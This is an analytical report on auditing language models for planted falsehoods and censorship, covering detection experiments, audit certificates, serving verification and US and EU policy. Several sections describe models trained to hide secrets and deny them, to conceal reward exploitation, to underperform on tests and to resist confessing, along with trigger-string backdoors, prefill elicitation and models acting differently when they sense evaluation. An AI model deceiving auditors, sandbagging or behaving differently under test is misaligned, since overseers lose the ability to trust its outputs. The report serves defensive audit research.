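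They next mixed unrelated web pages into the training data. Even one page for every ten planted documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, no investigator averaged a grade above 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, but the drop was large only in the small Llama model.

Slocum and colleagues had used that same one-to-one mix to plant the facts that survived challenge. They added the web pages to stop the model from bringing up the planted fact in unrelated conversations, but the mix probably also weakened the trace. The dilution tests used models with under two billion parameters and Slocum's main experiments used one with 70 billion, so nobody has shown directly that those facts would escape detection. Still, a planted fact can evidently survive challenge without the narrow training that the best-tested comparison method depends on.

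In a first draft of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues reported that their tools for reading activations did very well on a model trained to hide a secret word. They then realised that the narrow training had made the task unrealistically easy, so they retrained the model with ten times as much unrelated chat and reported weaker results.

### Blind audits

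In a blind audit, the investigators don't know what the researchers planted. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams discovered this. Those three could examine the weights and search the training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model. An outside auditor of Qwen3 has the weights but not the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another blind audit, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

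Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep one of three kinds of secret (a hidden word, an encoded instruction in the prompt, or the user's gender) and had a small auditing model guess it. The trained models used the secret in their answers but denied knowing it. Starting the model's reply, for example with "My secret is:", or having it write the user's next message revealed the instruction or the gender more than 90% of the time. Neither method worked well on the hidden word unless the auditor also asked for it in another language. Reading the model's activations helped less, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without first computing the secret, which may then be absent from the activations.

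The guessing was easier than a real audit because the auditing model knew what kind of secret to look for, and gender had only two possible answers. Casademunt and colleagues later tried some of the same techniques, such as writing the first words of the model's reply, on models that Chinese developers had censored.

AuditBench, the set of 56 altered Llama models built by Sheshadri and colleagues, allows a broader comparison of tools. It combines 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent could chat with each model and, in most runs, use one extra tool:

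| Extra tool | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings for the target's reply | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques, but without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
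| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper accounted for most of the difference. Without it, the agent often ignored the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it.

Steering towards honesty hurt the agent's performance because the steered models often confessed to things they had not been trained to do, and the agent wasted effort investigating these false confessions. Sparse autoencoders rarely helped, but on one version of the model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from one to eight out of 16 runs by showing it features related to AI governance. On another model, which cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected answers, they showed the agent features for programming competitions, but it still asked generic questions about puzzles.

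The way the researchers planted the behaviour affected the agent's success at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, whose models had trained on documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, whose models had trained on sample conversations displaying the behaviour and then received training that directly penalised confessions. Commercial developers also use sample conversations in post-training, so the hardest group is probably closer to a real insertion.

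None of the tools in AuditBench compared the target with the original model. Their modest results therefore don't contradict the high success rates that Minder and colleagues reported.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests that black-box audits work better when a model readily puts its bias into words. An auditing agent examined 163 models with planted biases about patients' characteristics, such as race, gender or age. Its black-box success correlated strongly (0.79) with how readily the models stated their biases. Tools that used the models' internals helped the agent find racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding age bias.

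### Training the suspect model further

Two recent methods get information from a suspect model by training it. One, from *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025), trains a small add-on using many altered copies of a model whose changes are known. The add-on then gets a new altered copy to describe its own changes in words. The method has worked in two proof-of-concept tests, one of them on planted knowledge.

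Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, teach the model the very behaviour they suspect it of having. They allow the training to change only a small share of the adjustable parameters, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn to show it openly with fewer changes than one that doesn't. The measure is

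R = score after limited training / score after full training

Researchers tested the limited training on five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt said nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks did not distinguish these models from harmless controls, but the limited training did. It also worked on seven AuditBench models, chosen because they showed their behaviour relatively clearly.

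Kane and colleagues also applied the method to models that nobody had altered for the experiment. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes produces false claims that it has run a piece of code. When training could change 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model.

The auditor has to guess the behaviour first, so the method is better suited to testing a suspicion than to finding an unsuspected falsehood. Kane and colleagues haven't tried it on false facts. A model merely trained on a lot of state media might also learn the official account quickly, so a high score on a false fact would not show that a developer had inserted it deliberately.

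### Planted facts and released models

The comparison methods are well suited to cases where a stranger uploads an altered copy of a well-known model, as Mithril Security did, because the original is publicly available. If the copy is supposed to be identical, an auditor may not need to examine activations, since any difference between the two files reveals the tampering. The activation and probability methods become useful when the uploader admits to some further training but hides part of what it taught the model.

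A developer's own insertion is much harder to isolate. Alibaba has never published a version of Qwen3 that differs only in its political training. The nearest substitute is the base model, which differs from the chat version by all of post-training. Minder and colleagues tried a similar comparison on two small models with planted facts, and their investigator still did about as well. But those models were trained on the planted facts last, in a separate block of documents on one subject. When they examined ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once, they found little or no readable trace. A few hundred examples about Xinjiang, scattered through a developer's normal post-training, would probably be more like ordinary chat training.

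Most of these experiments also measure only how often an auditor finds something that was planted. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so its success rates don't measure how often the same agent would wrongly report one in a clean model. Kane's matched controls partly address this problem.

The studies of fact editing all used models that the researchers had edited or trained themselves, and none reports a covert change to a single fact in a major released model. PoisonGPT was an announced demonstration on a copy of an existing model. Auditors have documented false answers in major releases, such as Qwen3's on the Uyghurs, but these cover whole subjects, which gives an auditor hundreds of chances to notice them. One altered date would give very few, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

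## What a third-party auditor could credibly certify

A city council choosing a model for its website can't be expected to weigh model diffing against multilingual probing. It wants a signed statement from someone who has checked the model. What an auditor can honestly sign depends on the methods behind it:

| Method | Access needed | What it detects | What it misses | Strongest claim it supports |
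|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets put to many models | Black-box | Refusals, omissions and official framing on the listed topics | Unlisted topics; slants that the reference models share | This model answers these questions differently from those models |
| One question in several languages or contexts | Black-box | Answers that change with the apparent reader | Censorship that is equally strong in every language | The model gives incompatible accounts of one event |
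| Comparison of service, weights and derivatives | The service and the weights | Filters; censorship that derivatives inherit | Anything present in every version | The block is in the service, not the weights |
| Automated topic search | Black-box, preferably with prefilling | Refused topics that nobody listed | Fluent falsehoods | The model refuses these topics |
| Model diffing | Both models' weights | Features that only one model has | Features both models share; many narrow changes | This feature contributes to these answers |
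| Study of a single model | Weights | Facts the model has learned but seldom states | Falsehoods the model has absorbed | The model has learned this fact and usually does not state it |
| Documents and admissions | Public, leaked or compelled records | Intention | What the model does in practice | The developer, or its government, asked for this |

To certify that a developer inserted a falsehood, an auditor needs documents as evidence of intent and test results as evidence of what the model does. Most auditors have only test results, so they can certify only a weaker claim about the model's behavior.

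### "This falsehood exists and is reproducible"

An auditor can most credibly certify that a model makes a specific false statement. The certificate lists the exact question, the settings, the outside sources for the true answer and a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone who doubts the result can download the same file, check the hash and ask the question again.

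Replies vary, so the auditor certifies how often the model gives the false answer. If it does so in 80 of 100 new conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 87%. A second laboratory that got 75% would confirm the finding, while a result of 20% would show that something in the set-up differs.

The certificate has to leave out the word "inserted", because a model repeating an answer doesn't show why it gives that answer. Certification works better for names, dates and numbers than for disputes such as Taiwan's status. The developer can easily make a certificate obsolete by training the next version to answer the tested question correctly while leaving related answers unchanged. An auditor can guard against this by testing a group of questions about the same event and publishing only some of them.

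When a model is available only through a closed service, auditors can't return to the model file to recheck a result. If the company changes the model the next day, the certificate depends on the auditor's own logs, so it helps if a second auditor asks the same question on the same day.

### "The failure rate on this defined question pool is below x"

Most buyers care more about how often a model fails than about any single answer. If a model answers n questions drawn at random from a pool without failing, the auditor can certify with 95% confidence that its failure rate on that pool is below about 3/n. A few failures raise this limit but don't rule out a certificate. The 3 becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 10.5 after five, so 1,000 answers with two failures support a limit of 0.63%. If the judge catches only 80% of false answers, the auditor divides that limit by 0.8 and gets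 about 0.79%.

A low overall failure rate can hide a problem in one subject. Suppose the pool has ten equal subjects, and 3,000 questions produce no failures. The overall limit is 0.1%, but each subject had only 300 questions. For the limits on all ten subjects to hold at once with 95% confidence, the auditor needs 99.5% confidence in each, which gives a limit of 5.3/300, or about 1.8%, per subject.

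The auditor has to choose the question pool, define a failure and set the number of questions before seeing any answers, and has to keep the questions secret from the developer. China's filing standard fails the secrecy condition because it lets developers train on their own test questions. Repeated audits can also make the result misleading. A model that fails on 0.3% of the pool has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 questions without a failure. If its developer quietly hires ten auditors, the chance that at least one of them reports a clean result is 40%. Medical researchers, who face a similar temptation, register trials before they start, and auditors could do the same with audits.

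### "This model differs from that one on these topics"

A certificate of difference is just as statistically sound, but its meaning depends on the reference model. It therefore has to name that model and its version, and give both models' scores.

Certifying that two models differ is much easier than certifying that they don't. If one model repeats a government's account in 20% of its answers and another does so in 30%, an auditor who asks each model about 290 questions has an 80% chance of detecting the gap. To show that two models with rates near 20% are within two percentage points of each other, the auditor needs about 3,100 questions per model, even if the models score exactly the same.

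An auditor often learns the most by comparing a model with an earlier version of it, and can then certify roughly when the answers changed, for example whether they changed before or after the 2025 order on "woke AI".

### "These instructions and training steps were disclosed and checked"

This certificate resembles a financial audit more than a laboratory test. The auditor reads the system prompts and their edit history, the rules for data labelers, the instructions for grading models and the lists of blocked words, then checks a sample against the files the company actually used. It is the only one of the five certificates that can provide much evidence about intention. It is less defensible than the first three because an outsider can't repeat the audit and it depends on the company handing over complete records.

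An auditor can do part of the checking mechanically. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that a developer save copies of the model throughout training and commit to the order of the data. An auditor can then re-run some segments of the training to check whether the disclosed data turn one saved copy into the next. Re-running takes a lot of compute, though, and a falsehood may need only a few hundred documents. If the developer concealed them all in one segment and the auditor re-runs a random 1% of the segments, the auditor has a 1% chance of re-running the segment that contains them.

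Even complete and honest records don't rule out inherited bias.

### "Nothing was inserted"

No amount of testing can support this last certificate, partly because it is a claim about the model's history. Two companies could have identical model files that give the wrong date for a massacre, one because of a misprint in a textbook and the other because an official asked for it. Every test would give the same result on both files.

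Testing can't even establish the weaker claim that no hidden falsehood exists. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give some kinds of model hidden behaviour that no feasible test will detect. A developer can defeat ordinary questioning with a simpler method, such as training the model to give a false answer only when the prompt contains one particular string of eight letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so an auditor trying a million a day would need about 570 years to try them all.

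An auditor can honestly write "we searched in these ways and found nothing". How much that should reassure anyone depends on how often the same search finds insertions that are really there. If p is the reader's suspicion before the audit and d is the chance that the audit would have found an insertion, then after a clean result the suspicion should be

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The AI agent that Sheshadri and colleagues tested found the hidden behaviour in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group of models. If a buyer initially thought there was a 10% chance of an insertion, a clean report from an auditor with that detection rate should lower the estimate only to about 8%. With a 90% detection rate, a clean report would lower it to about 1%.

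Auditors should measure their detection rate, d, and publish it. They could plant falsehoods in some copies of the model under audit, mix these with unaltered copies, and have a team that doesn't know which is which examine them all. The unaltered copies would also give a false-alarm rate, which most of the published experiments lack. The measured d would apply only to insertions like the planted ones, and a developer might use a method that is harder to detect.

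### A model certificate

This is roughly what a defensible certificate could look like. The model and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On the question pool below, the rate of false answers matching a government's published position is below 0.12% in English and 0.47% in Simplified Chinese |
| Model | Example-32B, downloaded on November 2, 2026; hash of the weights and chat template attached |
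| Test dates | November 9 to 20, 2026 |
| Settings | Developer's recommended settings; no system prompt, web search or filter |
| Question pool | 40,000 questions with checkable answers on the history and government of 60 countries, fixed on October 15 and withheld from the developer |
| Sample | 3,000 random questions in each language, with one answer to each |
| Definition of a failure | The answer states something that two independent sources contradict and that matches a government's published position |
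| Failures | None in English, six in Chinese |
| Grading | An LLM judge checked every answer, and two people reviewed every flag |
| Judge's errors | Caught 180 of 200 known false answers (95% interval: 85% to 93%); wrongly flagged 2.5% of accurate ones |
| Search for planted falsehoods | The same team, working blind, found 11 of 20 and raised one false alarm on 20 unaltered copies |
| Not covered | Omissions, opinions, images, other languages, the developer's own service, derivative models, and the cause of any failure |
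| Payment | A fund to which several buyers contribute; the developer paid nothing and saw the report when everyone else did |

With six failures, the 3 in the formula becomes 11.8, which gives a limit of 0.39% for Chinese. The auditor then divides both limits by 0.85, the low end of the estimated share of failures that the judge catches, because the judge missed 10% in the check and may have missed a larger share in the audit.

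In the definition of a failure, the condition about a government's position keeps ordinary errors from dominating the count. But it also excludes falsehoods that serve only the developer, such as a flattering account of its finances. A second pool could cover those.

The auditor should issue a separate certificate for the six Chinese failures, with each question and answer in full, because these failures may matter more to a reader than the percentage does.

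### Whether the tested model is the one people use

The invented certificate covers a file. Most people use a service, and the council's website will probably reach the model through some company's API. An auditor can test whether that API runs the certified file by comparing replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin set out the method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a copy of the published weights, collects several replies from each, and calculates

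MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are replies from the published weights, y and y′ are replies from the service, and k measures how similar two replies are. If the service runs the published weights with the same settings, replies from different groups are as similar as replies from the same group, and the result is close to zero. The auditor then shuffles the replies between the two groups many times to see how large a result chance alone would produce.

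A version of the test detected typical alterations, such as compression, about 77% of the time, using an average of ten replies per prompt. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave replies that didn't match the weights Meta had published, a mismatch most buyers would have had no way to detect.

A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because the provider may have compressed the model to save money or set it up slightly differently. But a certificate for one version may not hold for another. The compressed copy of R1 1776, for example, refused topics that the full version answered.

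A match between the served model and the certified one is weak evidence if the test prompts don't cover the topics in question. A provider could serve a model that differs only on Xinjiang, and a test that used prompts about cooking and algebra would find no difference. Anyone checking a certificate about political answers has to include political prompts, which again requires choosing topics.

Providers can also send only some requests to a different model. If one in ten goes there, MMD² is a hundredth of what it would be if all of them did, because it scales with the square of the share. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests using only text output were poor at detecting such partial substitution. Comparing the probabilities the model gives to each token works better, but many services don't reveal them. Closed models have no published weights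 to compare with, so the auditor can save replies from the day of the audit and look for later changes, but can't identify the model.

Hardware attestation lets a user check that a running model is the one the auditor certified. The model runs in a secure enclave, which isolates the computation from the machine's owner and the rest of the machine. When the enclave loads a program, it computes a hash of the program and the model file and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The user can then compare the signed hash with the one on the certificate. Any edit to the model file would change the hash, even an edit that affects only a few prompts or a single topic.

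OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot of the technology. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for working with confidential data, ran the pilot with Anthropic and staff of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They used the enclave feature of Nvidia's H100 chips to test an open-source model, which stood in for Anthropic's own, on a biology test set that UK AISI hosted.

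Attestation identifies the file but reveals nothing about its contents, so it is useful only together with an audit. It also covers only what the enclave loads, so the signed hash stays the same if the provider rewrites prompts or filters replies on another machine. In 2025, TEE.fail demonstrated an attack that extracts signing keys by tapping a server's memory connection. The attack needs physical access to the server, which a provider has if it runs its own data centre.

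The results of both checks apply only to the time of testing, and the company can change the model or its system prompt soon afterwards. A certificate for a downloaded file stays valid as long as the hash matches, though its question pool becomes less useful if the questions leak into later training. A certificate for a service should lapse whenever the model, prompt, search tool or filter changes. The company would have to report such changes, and the auditor would have to repeat the equality test at random times to catch unreported ones.

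### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and turned up the pollution controls. A language model could also come to behave differently during tests, without anyone planning it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported that when Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how likely transcripts were to be tests, it rated a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen real conversation 83% of the time. That model is now old, and there is little reason to expect newer ones to be worse at this.

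The 3/n limit assumes that the model answers the auditor's questions as it would answer the same questions from a customer. If it answers more candidly when tested, the certificate covers only its behavior during audits. A model could recognize an audit, because a list of 3,000 neat factual questions, each in a separate conversation, doesn't look much like ordinary use.

Auditors can make a test harder for the model to detect by hiding the questions inside real users' conversations and sending them through ordinary customer accounts over several weeks. With open weights, they can also look for a feature that tracks whether the model classifies the conversation as a test, suppress it, and see whether the answers change. These methods don't show that the model failed to detect the test, so a careful certificate would list the precautions the auditor took.

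### Access and independence

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors who can only send prompts will miss too much. They asked for white-box access and for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to a developer's data, code, documentation and internal test results. They wrote mainly about closed American models. Anyone can have white-box access to a Chinese open-weight model such as Qwen3, but nobody outside the company and the regulator can see its labelling rules. An auditor of Claude or GPT has no access to the weights but has more published documents to read.

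*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is the most developed proposal since then. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, runs AVERI, a non-profit set up to promote third-party audits of AI companies. The proposal defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. It covers safety and security practices, not political content, but its levels would suit audits for inserted falsehoods well. Of the five certificates here, the first three need little more than the lowest level, while a certificate that the company disclosed its training steps would need something close to the highest.

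The proposal also addresses the risks of companies paying for their own audits. A company that dislikes its auditor's findings can hire a different auditor the next year. For political content, funding from buyers can create as much of a conflict of interest as funding from developers, because Hirundo, CTGT and Aleph Alpha all sell something that would be in more demand if Chinese models did badly.

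Governments have money and access that universities lack, but the American government both audits AI and competes in it. Its testing centre, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. According to NIST, the administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models and assess the state of international competition. CAISI is also the American AI industry's main contact in the government. It has agreements to test developers' models before release, and it renegotiated earlier agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives, NIST says. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that one director, a former Anthropic employee, left after four days, reportedly under pressure. The centre was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and NIST's latest notices call it CAISSI.

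CAISI now has a role in federal purchasing. On March 18, 2026, it signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies and runs USAi, a platform where federal staff can try and adopt AI systems. CAISI will help write guidelines for testing models before agencies deploy them and build tools for measuring them afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The agreement covers performance, security and functionality, and doesn't mention censorship or accuracy on political subjects. GSA says the aim is to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely. If CAISI's methods come to include political questions, those methods will probably matter more than any university's study, because vendors will tune their models to pass.

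Nine days later CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the agreement as covering evaluations in which the model, the data or the test questions have to stay confidential. This could help with censorship audits, where a developer who sees the questions can train on them, and sharing a closed model's weights with an auditor risks a leak. An enclave could run the test without either side seeing what the other put in. In principle, a European or Chinese institute could test a closed American model this way, though nobody has announced such a plan.

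An auditor's independence matters more for some certificates than for others. If a rival government shows that a downloadable model gives a wrong date, anyone can check the result, so the government's motive hardly matters. The best case for government audits is that a rival may look harder than a neutral body would, and that governments have powers private auditors lack, such as the FTC's power to demand internal documents. A failure rate requires more trust because the auditor chose the test questions. Some of CAISI's benchmarks are private, which keeps developers from training on them but also stops outsiders from repeating the tests. The auditor's interests matter most when it clears its own country's models, because readers can't tell whether it searched thoroughly before reporting that it found nothing.

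No obvious candidate is fully neutral. UK AISI has assessed at least one Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, but Britain is a close ally of the United States, and the UK and US institutes have tested models together. Universities depend on grants, often from governments. It might be more practical for opposed parties to share the work. An American and a Chinese team could each write half of the questions, agree on sources for the answers before testing, and run the same questions on models from both countries. The audit would cover less than either team wanted, because they would throw out many questions they couldn't agree on, but any falsehood it found would be hard for anyone to dismiss.

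### The House report on Chinese open-weight models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compare these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) lists the investigation's subjects as the Chinese models' origin, data and training, possible unauthorised distillation from American models, and how companies acquire the Chinese models.

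The companies' own accounts are the most solid evidence, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises them. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer exchanges a day. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot, a fact that became public only after an outside developer noticed it. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families. It estimated that replacing a model built into a larger system could take six months, though it could switch most other uses almost immediately.

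The committees give less evidence about how the models affect users. Their fifth finding is that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. According to Bot Mutiny, the report supports this with research in which some models wrote less secure code after prompts on politically sensitive subjects. The published studies of that effect have serious weaknesses, and none shows that a developer intended it. The chairmen also warn that every product made from a Chinese model retains the original's training and behaviour. That is a fair worry when a company starts from the Chinese weights, as Airbnb did. But an audit of Qwen's answers about Xinjiang is poor evidence of how a customised copy performs an unrelated task, such as summarising a guest's complaint about a holiday flat.

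The report's 12 recommendations include an American programme for open-weight models, a standard for recording where a model came from, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairmen would also bar Chinese-developed models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and, with a narrow waiver, from federal systems and contract work.

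The bill of materials would help auditors because nobody can apply a certificate for a Moonshot model to Cursor without knowing that Cursor contains a Moonshot model. The waiver is harder to design. If it requires vendors to show that nobody inserted anything, no vendor, American or foreign, can ever qualify. A usable waiver would have to require vendors to report a failure rate on a defined pool for the exact file the agency will run.

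Much of the case against restrictions predates the report. In a letter, Microsoft (2026) accepts that modified open models are hard to trace, but argues that defenders against AI-assisted hacking need models as capable as the attackers'. Brookings, a think tank, argues that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and points to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. These arguments are about security and trade, so they would hold even if every Chinese model gave false answers about Tiananmen.

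Other critics want testing to come before, or instead of, a ban. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), MacCarthy proposes mandatory safety tests for all models, regardless of origin. This is the fairest of the proposals, and it would produce comparison figures for American models, which many studies of Chinese models lack. But the existing American safety review is voluntary and apparently leaves out open-weight models, as MacCarthy wrote in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). The Atlantic Council would rather the United States and its allies agree on evaluation standards.

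*Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, and also published in Just Security, is more favorable to restricting Chinese models but calls for publishing test results first. It warns that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies, and notes that no ban can recall weights people have already downloaded. It also says that Chinese developers neither test their models rigorously nor publish much about them. That is too sweeping, since DeepSeek has published detailed technical reports and some safety tests, but the article is right that outsiders have had to do most of the political testing.

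In *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, published in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, Gao and Huang (2026) describe American scrutiny as a campaign to spread fear and doubt about Chinese models through reports that deliberately link them to security and ideology. The American government has a commercial interest in such reports, and part of the House report's evidence is in a classified annex that outsiders cannot check. But when anyone can reproduce a model's false statement from the downloaded file, suspicion about the motive for reporting it does not refute the finding.

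### European duties

The European Union's AI Act doesn't prohibit models from giving a government's version of history, or require developers to disclose that they trained a model to do so. Some of the duties it imposes could still help an auditor. They have applied to newly released general-purpose models since August 2025, wherever the developer is based, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

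The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models, which it says pose "systemic risk", to evaluate them and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers should assess several risks, including "harmful manipulation", which covers the strategic distortion of people's beliefs, and should generally bring in independent evaluators. A national programme of inserted falsehoods might count as harmful manipulation, but one altered date almost certainly wouldn't.

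The Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if a company's documents don't show whether it complies or if the office is investigating systemic risks. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. An auditor with this mandate could see more of a closed model than any university group, and would work for a government with fewer leading AI companies to protect than the American or Chinese one, though Europe does have some, including Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

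All developers, including those that give their models away, must publish a summary of their training data. For text they collected from the web, developers use the Commission's template to list the top 10% of domains by volume. An auditor could check this list for government news sites, but most of the state-directed text that Waight and colleagues found was on other kinds of sites.
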